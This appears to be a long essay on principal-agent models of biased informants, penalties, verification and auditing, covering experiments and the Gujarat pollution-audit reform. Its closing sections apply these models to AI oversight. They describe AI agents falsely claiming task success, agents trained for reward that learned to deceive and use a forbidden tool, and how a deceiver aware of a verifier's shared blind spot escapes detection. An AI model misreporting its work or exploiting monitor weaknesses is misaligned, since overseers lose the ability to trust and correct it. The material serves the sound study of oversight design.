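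The agent can also pay for monitoring to stop before the supervisor finds anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. In the verification game, such a payment lowers *v* instead of *h*, and it leaves no false report for a later inquiry to find.

### When a weaker institution informs better

Less independence normally makes reports less useful, but Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) found in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* that this is not always true when the interested party decides how informative the report will be.

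In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one; a small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more, invests nothing if it puts it at 1/4 or less, and otherwise makes the small investment. The leader announces the report's method in advance. The bank follows that method with a known probability, called its credibility, and otherwise publishes whatever the leader wants. The firm cannot tell whether the bank followed the method.

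With a fully independent bank, the leader picks a method that gives the right answer three times in four. Good news brings a large investment and bad news a small one. The firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

If credibility is only 2/3, that report no longer works. The leader would publish good news whenever she could interfere, so the firm would not make a large investment on the basis of good news. To make good news believable again, she has to commission a perfectly accurate report. With probability 1/2 the economy is good and the firm hears good news, and with probability 1/6 the economy is bad but the leader hides it. Good news therefore still means a 3/4 chance of a good economy. The firm invests heavily after good news and stays out after bad news, and its expected payoff is 1/3.

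The paper's numbers imply that the firm gains from lower credibility only as credibility falls from 3/4 to 2/3. When credibility is at least 3/4, the leader can reproduce the fully independent outcome, so the firm's profit is no more than 1/4. Just below 2/3, even a perfect report cannot make good news convincing enough, so the leader stops informing the firm and its profit drops back to 1/4.

Lipnowski and colleagues find that such gains can arise when a fully credible sender would want to convey something between good and bad news. Congress, which can only accept or reject, never gains in this way. If it thinks 30 per cent of rules are good and the association designs the study, its average payoff is 0 at every level of credibility. When an audit's quality is fixed, as in the captured-auditor model, interference can only make the audit's approval worth less.

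### Alarms that ring in one direction

Biased informants can mislead a principal by choosing which true facts to report. Cameron and Gordon give the example of civil engineers, whose trade association will always give the nation's infrastructure a failing grade. Voters learn nothing from that grade, though the association's silence might be good news. Cameron and Gordon also show that selective reporting changes what officials do, even when every report is true.

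In their model, an incumbent chooses between keeping the existing policy and changing it. A skilled incumbent knows which is right, while a less skilled one has a hunch that is right with probability *q*. A challenger may obtain hard evidence about the choice and publishes it only if it shows a mistake.

Suppose the incumbent's hunch favours change and is right 70 per cent of the time, and that the challenger finds proof of a mistaken change 60 per cent of the time but proof of mistaken inaction only 20 per cent of the time. If the incumbent follows his hunch, his risk of exposure is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If he does nothing, the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so he does nothing, though he thinks it is probably wrong. In general, an incumbent whose hunch favours change acts against it when the chance of proof of a mistaken change, divided by the chance of proof of mistaken inaction, exceeds *q* ÷ (1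 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the hunch is right.

If the incumbent can publicise his successes with hard evidence, the distortion disappears, because he and the challenger together publish everything. The distortion can remain when the informant is an activist group that wants the existing policy whatever the facts. If the incumbent does what the group wants and it turns out badly, both want to hide the evidence. Cameron and Gordon call this implicit collusion, which requires no bribe or meeting.

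*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models clients who complain only about refusals. The official is penalised when an investigation finds a mistake, so he can protect himself by approving requests.

Under his conditions, suppose the official's judgement is right 80 per cent of the time and he thinks he should refuse. A refusal has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, in which case the client complains. An approval has a 0.8 chance of being wrong, but the client won't complain about it. The official refuses only if 0.2 times the chance that a complaint is investigated is no more than 0.8 times the chance that an uncontested approval is. A manager who investigates every complaint must therefore also examine at least a quarter of approvals. If she can examine only a tenth of approvals, she has to ignore 60 per cent of complaints, although every complaint in this model is justified.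 Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, found that clients' feedback improves decisions when they want what the principal wants, and can make matters worse when they don't.

Los Angeles may have run into this problem. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, the city's police department used to investigate between 50 and 70 per cent of complaints, but from 1998 it investigated all of them and imposed heavier penalties. Dismissals rose from an average of 13 a year to 55 in 1998. Narcotics arrests fell by half between 1998 and 2001, which Prendergast attributes to officers avoiding situations that might lead to a complaint. The reforms followed a scandal in the anti-gang squads that could also have changed how officers worked, so the figures are consistent with his model but don't prove it.

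### Two rivals

One remedy for a biased informant is to add a second with the opposite bias. Lupia and McCubbins recommend this because the second informant would want to expose the first one's lies. They add in a footnote that a second informant who cannot change the principal's beliefs will probably have no effect on the first. So the remedy depends on what the second informant can show her.

The case for competition among informants is strongest when they can withhold evidence but not forge it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the argument, if in every state of the world some informant wants that state known, the informants will together reveal all the facts. An association that wants every rule accepted will publish any proof that a rule is good, and an environmental group that wants every rule rejected will publish any proof that it is bad.

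*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this requires competition between informants. A sophisticated principal who knows what an informant wants and what he could prove may need only one informant, because she can treat his silence as an admission. A less sophisticated or less informed principal cannot do this, and competition generally helps her only if the informants' interests are opposed enough. For example, a Congress that inferred nothing from the association's silence would need the environmental group.

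Evidence is also often missing. Suppose 80 per cent of rules are good and each side has proof in 60 per cent of the cases where proof would help it. With no informants, Congress accepts every rule and gets an average payoff of 0.6. The association alone adds nothing, because Congress would accept the rule even if the association stayed silent. The environmental group alone raises the average to 0.72 by exposing 12 of the 20 bad rules in every 100. Adding the association leaves it at 0.72, so the contest between the two contributes nothing. The valuable informant here is the one who argues against what Congress would do anyway.

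When neither side can prove anything, the association calls every rule better, the group calls every rule worse, and Congress learns nothing. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, concludes from theory and experiments that competition between two experts need not make either truthful, and that it produces truth only in combination with institutions. The institutions covered in the rest of that dissertation are penalties and verification.

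The combination can work in the game with costly checks, where a check cost Congress 2, a wrong acceptance cost it 10, and a single association's lies left it with 3.75 per rule. Suppose the environmental group also reports on each rule and faces the same $40 million penalty for an exposed lie, and Congress checks only when the two disagree. If the association praises a bad rule, the group condemns it, Congress checks, and the association pays the penalty. The group is caught in the same way if it condemns a good rule. Both therefore tell the truth and always agree, so Congress gets 5 per rule without paying for any checks.

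Congress's threat to check is also credible, which it was not with one informant. If the two informants disagreed and Congress thought each equally likely to be lying, a check would be worth 5 to it and cost 2. The rivalry would be useless again if a check cost more than 5. It would also be useless if Congress were prejudiced enough to blame every disagreement on the association's dishonesty, because Congress would then reject the rule without checking and the group could safely condemn good rules.

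### Several auditors and a shared blind spot

A principal who doubts one auditor can appoint more. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, applies the idea to personal AI agents that report whether they have completed a task. Several separate checks examine each claim, and the principal treats it as false if any check finds an inconsistency. If the checks fail independently, the probability that a false claim escapes all of them is the product of their miss rates:

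(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ),

where *s* is the chance that a given check catches a false claim. Three checks that each catch 80 per cent of lies would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent.

Su also presents the product as a ceiling on the share of claims that are false, which doesn't follow. If an agent fails at 90 tasks out of 100 and loses only the gain from the lie when caught, it may as well claim success every time. A check that catches half of the lies then leaves 45 false claims and 10 true ones, so 82 per cent of the surviving claims are false, above the supposed ceiling of 50 per cent. The product measures how often a lie escapes, but the share of false claims also depends on how often agents lie, which depends on the penalty.

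Independence among auditors matters even more. Suppose no auditor can detect 100 of 1,000 lies because all the auditors rely on the same company's data. Each auditor working alone still catches 800 of the 1,000, so testing them individually would not reveal this shared weakness.

| Number of auditors | Lies that escape if failures are independent | Lies that escape with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
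| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 40 | 111 |
| 3 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

Because the auditors share a blind spot, the second one provides nearly all the benefit of adding auditors, and at least 100 lies escape however many are added. A weaker auditor with different sources can do better than a strong one with the same sources. If the second auditor caught only half of all lies but failed independently of the first, 100 would escape instead of 111.

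The figures hold only if lies fall into the blind spot by chance. An informant who knows where the blind spot is will tell only lies that fall in it, and the verifier will catch none of them.

Overlap in the lies that auditors catch can also determine whether they deter lying. The association tells the truth only if the risk of exposure is at least 20 per cent. One auditor who exposed lies 10 per cent of the time would not deter it, and neither would two independent ones, who would raise the risk to 19 per cent. Three independent auditors would raise it to 27 per cent and make the association honest. Three who always caught the same lies would leave the risk at 10 per cent, so they would not deter it.

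Agreement among auditors is weaker evidence when they are not independent. If the association is a friend with probability 0.4 and each auditor is honest with probability 0.5, one confirmation raises Congress's belief in its praise to 0.57, two independent ones to 0.73 and three to 0.84. If the association pays all three auditors, so that they are either all honest or all captured, three confirmations raise the belief only to 0.57, the same as one.

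More auditors also produce more false alarms, which Su's formula leaves out. If each of three independent auditors wrongly flags 10 per cent of true claims, about 27 per cent of true claims will draw at least one false flag. But a larger panel is harder to bribe. The association would pay at most $50 million in total to hide a lie, so if five auditors have all found it, the average bribe cannot exceed $10 million, and any one of them can expose the lie by publishing.

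## What have experiments with liars, penalties and auditors found?

The thresholds in the models assume that the informant calculates what a lie is worth to him and the principal calculates how far to believe him. Experimenters have put people in both roles and paid them according to the outcome. Heavy penalties and certain verification mostly make people honest, as the models predict. Weaker penalties and less certain verification have erratic effects, and principals often ignore evidence they should trust. A field experiment in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, which cut false reports by about four fifths.

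### Advice from someone who may profit from mistakes

In their 1998 book, Lupia and McCubbins tested the model with coin tosses. In the design that Lupia describes, one subject plays a voter and earns $1 for each toss she predicts correctly. Another plays an adviser and tells her "heads" or "tails". In the early trials, the experimenters pay the adviser either when she is right or when she is wrong. In other trials, hidden die rolls determine whether he shares her interests and whether he knows how the coin landed. Some trials add a penalty for lying, a cost of speaking, or verification.

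A coin toss sets the prior at one half, so a voter without useful advice is right half the time. Lupia and McCubbins measured both persuasion (whether the voter follows the advice) and reasoned choice (whether she chooses as she would with better information). The two measures can differ when the voter is mistaken about her adviser.

They expected both persuasion and reasoned choice when the penalty or the chance of verification was large enough, and neither otherwise. With hidden replacement and a known opponent, the chance of verification, *v*, had to be above one half. Lupia concludes that, in a range of experimental settings, people could choose competently without detailed knowledge.

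A telephone survey of 1,464 people tested the part of the theory about trust. Interviewers told most respondents that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons, then asked for their own opinion. A fifth heard no host's opinion. The interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the subject and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia reads the results as showing that perceived knowledge and trust drive persuasion, and that a shared ideology matters only through them. Respondents could not check what they were told, so the survey bears on *c* and *k* but not on verification.

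### Cutting the penalty and the chance of verification

Legislators and voters usually have some ability to judge for themselves, but people guessing a coin toss have none. Boudreau therefore used two-choice questions from the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Students had 60 seconds per question. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for a blank. A control group worked alone. In the other groups one student, the endorser, saw the correct answer and told the rest "a" or "b", truthfully or not.

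In one condition the endorser earned 50 cents for each student who answered correctly. In all the others he gained 50 cents for each wrong answer and lost 50 cents for each right one, and he faced either a fixed penalty for every lie or some chance of verification. Verification used hidden replacement. A die roll decided whether the experimenter checked, and the endorser paid a $2 fine for each lie caught.

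A typical session had eleven students answering, and a lie that fooled all of them would turn the endorser's loss of $5.50 into a gain of $5.50, so *g* was at most $11. A penalty of $15 is larger than that, but penalties of $5 and $1 are not. With a $2 fine, the honesty threshold *g* ÷ (*g* + *t*) is 11 ÷ 13, or about 0.85. Boudreau lists 90 per cent verification among the conditions in which the endorser might do better by lying, but 0.9 is above this threshold, so the endorser should tell the truth.

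| Condition | Does honesty always pay the endorser best? | Average earnings per question | Weaker students | Stronger students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No endorser | $0.13 | $0.07 | $0.25 |
| Shared interests | Yes, if students listen | $0.42 | $0.36 | $0.42 |
| $15 penalty | Yes | $0.39 | $0.36 | $0.43 |
| $5 penalty | No | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.19 |
| $1 penalty | No | $0.17 | $0.13 | $0.23 |
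| 100% verification | Yes | $0.39 | $0.43 | $0.42 |
| 90% verification | Yes | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.27 |
| 70% verification | No | $0.16 | $0.18 | $0.15 |
| 50% verification | No | $0.23 | $0.26 | $0.25 |
| 30% verification | No | $0.08 | $0.02 | $0.15 |

(The weaker students had SAT mathematics scores of 450 to 620 and the stronger ones 740 to 800. The average also includes those in between.)

With the $15 penalty or guaranteed verification, students earned three times as much as those who worked alone, and the weaker ones did about as well as the stronger ones. As the theory predicts, an opponent facing a heavy enough penalty was nearly as useful as a friend.

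Results in the 90 per cent row are much further from equilibrium. Even if the endorser had tried to lie every time, nine messages in ten would have been true, and a student who copied every message would have averaged 40 cents. Students averaged 25. Unless they were unlucky with the dice, they must have disregarded many true messages, presumably because they knew that the endorser wanted them to fail. They showed a little of the same distrust when verification was certain, earning 39 cents a question although copying would have earned 50.

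The remaining rows follow no clear order. Students did better with 50 per cent verification than with 70, and better with a $1 penalty than with $5. Some of this may reflect how the endorser judged each question, since, as Boudreau points out, he has no reason to risk even a $1 penalty on a question that most students will get right by themselves. But chance probably explains much of it. Each session had a single endorser, so the 90 per cent condition, with 33 students, and the 50 per cent condition, with 31, had about three endorsers each. One habitual liar could change a condition's average considerably, and the significance tests treat each student as a separate observation.

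Stronger students never gained significantly from the weaker institutions. At 70 and 30 per cent verification they earned 15 cents, compared with 25 cents for similar students who worked alone. That difference may also be due to chance, but unreliable advice can plausibly hurt a student who would have found the answer herself.

Boudreau also tested verification and penalties together. Adding a 30 per cent chance of verification to the $15 penalty did not raise earnings, which were 38 cents with both and 39 cents with the penalty alone. But two weak institutions together did better than either alone. Boudreau's explanation is that people save attention by using only as many cues as they need. The honesty threshold would also produce this pattern, because extra deterrence has no effect on an endorser who is already honest.

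### Two experts who want opposite things

Boudreau's second experiment, run with McCubbins, tested the theory of competing informants on 144 students. For each question, two new experts saw the answer and spoke in turn. One earned money when the students were right and the other when they were wrong. The students knew this but didn't know which expert was which.

| Condition | Friendly expert told the truth | Opposed expert told the truth | Students' earnings per question | Control group on the same questions |
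|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | 10 of 12 times | 3 of 12 times | $0.19 | $0.13 |
| $15 penalty | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | $0.43 | $0.11 |
| Certain verification | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | $0.50 | $0.13 |

Competition alone usually gave the students one true answer and one false one, with no way to tell which was which. They earned slightly more than the control group, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). With 78 students answering only two questions in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

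The 50 cents in the last row is the most a student could earn. It is weak evidence of deterrence, because the experimenter would have corrected any lie before reading it out. Better evidence is that the opposed experts chose the truth every time. Students earned only 39 cents when a single endorser faced certain verification, which is odd because every message they heard was bound to be true in both cases. Two speakers who agree may be more convincing than one, even when the second adds no information, but the two experiments also used different numbers of questions.

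A $15 penalty makes honesty the best choice whatever anyone else does, but a smaller penalty can be enough when the rival is honest. If the opposed expert contradicts an honest rival, the students can't tell who is lying, so they fall back on their own ability and earn about 13 cents each instead of 50. The lie saves the opposed expert 37 cents for each of eleven students, or about $4, whereas a lone endorser whom everybody believed could gain $11. A $5 penalty should then deter the expert with a rival but not the lone endorser.

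This may help to explain a result in *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?*, which reports similar experiments with competing experts. Smaller penalties and lower chances of verification could close the gap between stronger and weaker subjects as much as large ones did. Letting the experts exchange reasons for their answers also closed it. The finding that people learn nothing from competition alone is less certain than the dissertation suggests. *Adversarial Competition, Expert Testimony, and Decision Making* describes a laboratory test of competing experts before jurors, and the results contradicted the predictions of cheap-talk games.

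### A principal who can check only one claim

In these experiments the experimenter did the checking, but in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) let the players choose what to check. They used a game taken from the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. The sender sees two cards, each equally likely to show any number from 1 to 9. The hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11, which happens in 36 of the 81 possible hands. He tells the receiver what both cards are, and can lie without penalty. She turns over one card, then accepts or rejects the hand. She earns a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and he earns a point whenever she accepts.

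The game has many sequential equilibria. In the best ones for the receiver, she accepts exactly the hands that contain a 7, an 8 or a 9. For example, she can turn over whichever card the sender claims is higher and accept if it is at least 7. A sender with a 7 and a 2 then tells the truth about the 7 and exaggerates the 2. The receiver wrongly accepts 12 of the 81 possible hands, such as 9 and 1, and wrongly rejects three, such as 6 and 6, so she is right 81 per cent of the time. In the worst equilibrium for her, she ignores what the sender says, turns over a card at random and accepts if it is at least 6. She is then right 75 per cent of the time.

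Pairs of subjects played 1,440 rounds, and the receivers were right in 78 per cent of them. So their payoffs lay between those of the worst and best equilibria, but neither side was playing an equilibrium strategy:

- Senders with a bad hand admitted it 19 per cent of the time. Even among those who held a 7 or higher and could have got away with a lie in the best equilibrium, 17 per cent told the truth.
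- Receivers turned over the card with the higher claim only 65 per cent of the time when the two claims differed and the sender claimed a good hand. No receiver did so every time.
- When the card matched the claim, receivers usually accepted, even if it was low. They accepted 23 per cent of the bad hands that contained nothing above 6, all of which they should have rejected.

Receivers lost more than they gained by sometimes checking the lower claim. They did catch the exaggerated card some of the time, so they accepted only 44 per cent of the bad hands with a high card, whereas in the best equilibrium they would accept them all.

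Burdea and colleagues then calculated how various rules would have done against the senders' actual behaviour. A receiver who turned over the higher claimed card, and accepted only if the sender claimed a good hand and the card was both as claimed and at least 7, would have been right 85 per cent of the time. This rule does better than the best equilibrium because some senders admit to a bad hand or misreport their high card. Receivers mostly did not take advantage of that honesty. Their decisions showed no further trend after the first five of the 30 rounds, so the errors were not just those of beginners.

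In a second version the sender chose which card to show. Senders showed the higher card 96 per cent of the time, and receivers were right in 77 per cent of rounds, not significantly different from the 78 per cent when receivers chose. Receivers had gained almost nothing from choosing the card themselves, because they chose badly. Even in the best equilibrium they would have gained nothing, since Glazer and Rubinstein had shown that the receiver's highest payoff is the same whoever chooses.

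### Auditors in Gujarat

Laboratory liars play for a few dollars, and the experimenter's honesty is never in doubt. The Indian state of Gujarat provided a test with real auditors. Since 1996 it had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. The experiment ran for two years and made four changes:

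1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

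In terms of the small game, the reform lowered *g*, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring him. It raised *v* from close to zero to 0.2 and also raised *t*, at first only through the implied threat of losing the work.

Under the old system, many auditors can't have taken any measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of ordinary factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers' repeat visits found 59 per cent of these factories above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Auditors also overstated the pollution of some very clean factories, perhaps because inventing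 a passing figure cost less than measuring the real one.

Across all pollutants, the reform reduced false reports of compliance by 81 per cent. The published estimates also let us calculate what the regulator could learn from an audit. The last two rows of this table assume that auditors made mistakes only in the factory's favour.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
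| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of excessive readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading the auditor passed was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

An ordinary auditor's approval moved the probability of compliance only from 56 to 66 per cent. In the model of the captured auditor, where *h* is the chance that an auditor is honest, the reform raised *h* from about 0.35 to about 0.86. These figures are rough because pollution varies from day to day and the engineers visited after the auditors, so some honest readings will look false.

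Yet *h* wasn't a fixed trait of the auditors. Some firms audited both ordinary and reformed factories at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a reformed one. So the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest firms, and a regulator who vets auditors for good character may learn little about how they will report once a factory is paying them.

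The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Reported pollution at reformed factories had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just when accuracy began to affect pay. Near the end of the second year, the engineers began to recheck ordinary factories without warning the auditors. Auditors who had recently had such a visit then reported more accurately at ordinary factories, but not at reformed ones, where they already expected checks. An informant should respond this way on learning that *v* is higher than he thought. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would be.

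The reformed audits were better but still not completely honest. For particles in boiler smoke, 39 per cent of the auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the engineers' readings.

### From truthful reports to less pollution

Pollution also fell, with readings at reformed factories averaging 0.21 standard deviations lower than at ordinary ones in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Part of this difference comes from a few ordinary factories with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those factories had long records of violations.

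Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The likely reason is that factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

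The results for air and water also illustrate that verification gives the principal, here the regulator, better information. Whether anyone changes their behaviour depends on how she uses it. Auditors' honesty improved about twice as much for air pollutants as for water pollutants, but only water pollution fell noticeably. It fell by 0.30 standard deviations, and that estimate is imprecise.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the engineers who recheck the readings began to collude with the auditors.

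## What do the models say about independent auditors of governments and AI systems?

In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins argue that a legislature abdicates by delegating to experts, as Weber feared, only if it lacks the resources to investigate for itself and all four conditions for learning (costly action, penalties for lying, shared interests and verification) are absent. A legislature can create some of these conditions by law, so they conclude that democracy can work even when the experts know far more than the legislators.

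Their claim is wrong about when the agency gains control, though. A legislature that learns nothing can still refuse rules on the basis of its prior, so its ignorance gives the agency control only when the prior favours acceptance. If Congress thinks that 40 per cent of rules are good, it rejects them all and loses the benefit of delegating, but the agency gets nothing either. At 60 per cent, Congress accepts every rule, including the 40 bad ones in each 100. Meeting one condition also doesn't guarantee that Congress keeps control, since an informant it has reason to trust can still deceive it.

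### Counting verifiers in three legislatures

In *Who Controls?*, Lupia and McCubbins apply the theory to ordinary members of the US, Japanese and British legislatures. They ask how many people could check what leaders, committees and officials tell a member, and how free the member is to act on what those people reveal. A verifier must know the facts and have a reason to reveal them, such as a penalty for lying or a known conflict of interest with the first informant. Constitutions that divide power therefore tend to produce verifiers.

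| Legislature | Who could check the leaders' account | Freedom to act on what a member learns |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The president, the other chamber, and budget committees that watch the committees proposing programmes | High: candidates win their own primaries |
| Japan, before the 1993 coalition | The ruling party's policy committees, groups of members with expertise in one field, and advisory councils that include interest groups | Limited: the party endorses candidates and its leaders supply much of their money, though an independent can win |
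| Britain | Few: a weak upper house and temporary committees that the leadership controls | Low: candidates need the party's endorsement and have little personal following |

They rank American members first on both counts, Japanese members second and British members a close third. They expected coalition government in Japan to add verifiers, because parties that share a cabinet compete with one another.

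This comparison illustrates the theory but hardly tests it, because it counts people who might verify without estimating how often they do or whether members choose better as a result. Many of those people are also only rivals, and in Boudreau's experiment students learned little from two experts with opposite interests until a penalty or verification backed up what the experts said. The count also leaves out Britain's National Audit Office, which Parliament established under a 1983 Act and which reports to it much as the GAO reports to Congress.

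Voting records would not settle whether oversight works because, as Lupia and McCubbins point out, a legislature that never amends anything may be powerless, or may have agents who propose only what it will like. A real test would change only the verification, as the Gujarat experiment nearly did for polluting factories.

### Advice to legislatures, and a limit on it

Lupia and McCubbins advise legislatures to punish lies, encourage rival informants and choose informants who share the legislature's aims. They warn against relying on the choice of informant alone, because a trusted informant can still mislead the legislature. Penalties and verification protect a legislature that has chosen badly. Lupia and McCubbins expect rivalry to work best on issues that matter to many informed groups, which suggests that obscure rules need an official auditor most.

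Much of this already exists in American law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 makes agencies announce their plans, invite comments and publish drafts, which takes effort and gives outsiders time to object. Environmental statutes widened the range of people who can challenge an agency in court, and some agencies set up offices to help pay for such challenges. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 created the GAO and the president's budget office, now the Office of Management and Budget. Lupia and McCubbins call both "verifier" agencies, but the budget office works for the president, who also appoints the heads of most agencies it reviews. By their criteria, the budget office counts as a verifier only when it faces a penalty for misleading Congress or has a known conflict with the agency.

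A principal who learns the truth must also be able to act on it, as Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge in *Who Controls?*. Members whose leaders control their nominations could punish those leaders only by acting together, and nobody wants to go first. Congress has a similar problem with the chemical rule. A resolution striking it down needs the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers to override a veto, and the president's appointee probably issued the rule.

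In the small game, an auditor's value depends on how many rules it reports on and how often Congress can block the ones it wants to stop. Suppose half of all rules are good, a rule takes effect unless Congress blocks it, and Congress succeeds in blocking a share *a* of the rules it wants to stop. If an auditor discloses the truth about a share *v* of rules and Congress has no other information, Congress's average payoff is 0.5 × *v* × *a* per rule. The payoff is 0.045 if the auditor reports on 90 per cent of rules and Congress can block a tenth of those it wants to stop, and 0.125 if both shares are half.

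An agency that expects no veto also has no reason to moderate its proposals, so the auditor no longer influences them either. However, the two quantities may not be independent, because a damning public report can win votes for blocking a rule, in which case better verification also raises *a*.

### Users who check their own AI systems

Someone who gives a task to an AI system and reads its account of the result is in Congress's position, except that the agent and the informant are the same system. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats the user as both the principal and the verifier. A fluent answer is cheap talk because it looks the same whether or not it is right, and the user has to do the work of finding out.

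Hila argues that users collectively face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The paper assumes the order of the payoffs and offers no data, but an example can show what the assumption requires. Two analysts each use AI to draft half of a report. An analyst loses 3 points by checking their half, and each unchecked half does 4 points of damage, which the two share equally. If both check, each loses 3, and if neither does, each loses 4. If only one checks, that analyst loses 5 and the other loses 2. Each analyst therefore loses 1 point less by not checking, whatever the other does.

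The dilemma arises because a check costs more than one analyst's share of the damage but less than the total. A user who suffers all the damage from an error only has to decide whether a check is worth the cost.

Hila expects delegation to become hard to reverse as people who check fall behind those who don't, errors spread and users lose the skill to spot them. The proposed remedies include audits, disclosure rules and penalties. In the example, an outside audit of one half in five would be enough to keep users careful if the fine for an unchecked half were more than 5. The audit acts on the users, so it would work even if nothing could change how the AI reports.

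### How often can an AI verifier be wrong?

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the user's own checks with two further AI models. The principal is a human evaluator who sees only the agent's final result and rewards it by a fixed rule. The informant is a monitor, which reads the full record of what the agent did and either accuses it of deception or reports none. The verifier is a fixed language model that rules on every claim the monitor makes.

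The monitor earns *c* for exposing a real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −*c* for anything else, such as an invented accusation or a missed deception. The agent loses an amount proportional to the verifier's score. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate in every equilibrium. The penalty must outweigh the agent's gain from deceiving, much as in the honesty threshold.

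With an imperfect verifier, the result still holds if the average score for any claim is wrong by less than *c* ÷ 2 and the penalty is still large enough. A correct report scores at least *c* more than an incorrect one. If errors lower the correct report's score by ε and raise the incorrect one's by ε, the correct report still scores higher as long as 2ε is less than *c*. When the verifier wrongly rules on an accusation, it gives −*c* instead of *c* or the reverse, an error of 2*c*. The average error therefore stays below *c* ÷ 2 if the verifier misjudges such claims less than a quarter of the time.

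Li and colleagues measured these errors for several designs. In the full design, the monitor must quote the record, exact text matching checks that the quotations appear in it, and the verifier then reasons about whether they support the accusation.

| Verifier | Valid accusations it rejects | False accusations it approves | How often the trained agent uses a forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0% |
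| Full design, Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Full design, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Without text matching | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% |
| Without the reasoning step | 87.1% | 0% | 100% |

The designs whose average errors were within the limit produced agents that left the forbidden tool alone, and the other designs did not. This agrees with the theorem, but the table does not show that the theorem's condition holds, because the condition limits the error on every possible claim and the table reports only averages. A verifier that rejects 9 per cent of valid accusations overall might reject all the valid accusations of one kind, in which case the theorem would guarantee nothing.

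The agents were small open models that Li and colleagues had first trained to maximize reward, which taught them to deceive. In a question-answering test, the agents used a forbidden source of answers nearly every time. After training in the game they never did, and they answered correctly without it 38 to 47 per cent of the time. In a role-playing test, where the agent might hide a mistake or a conflict of interest from a user, the rate of deception fell from 31–93 per cent to 6–9 per cent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged those conversations and agreed with human judges on 93 per cent of a sample. The remaining rate of deception is about the same as the judge's 7 per cent rate of disagreement with people.

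### Honest AI systems whose information fails to help

An AI system that shares the principal's goals can still fail her if she does not know how to interpret its messages. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models an AI that knows whether its proposed action is safe and a human who knows how much she minds the harm. The human is the principal, the AI is both agent and informant, and there is no verifier. The AI can act at once or ask first, which lowers its payoff, and the human can then let it proceed or stop it.

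In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket has partly collapsed, which happens 30 per cent of the time. The robot can detect a collapsed bracket, but the operator can't. On her prior, the retrieval has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would approve it. If she does not treat a request as evidence, she also approves it when asked. The robot therefore has no reason to spend 100 on asking, and it pulls the load down.

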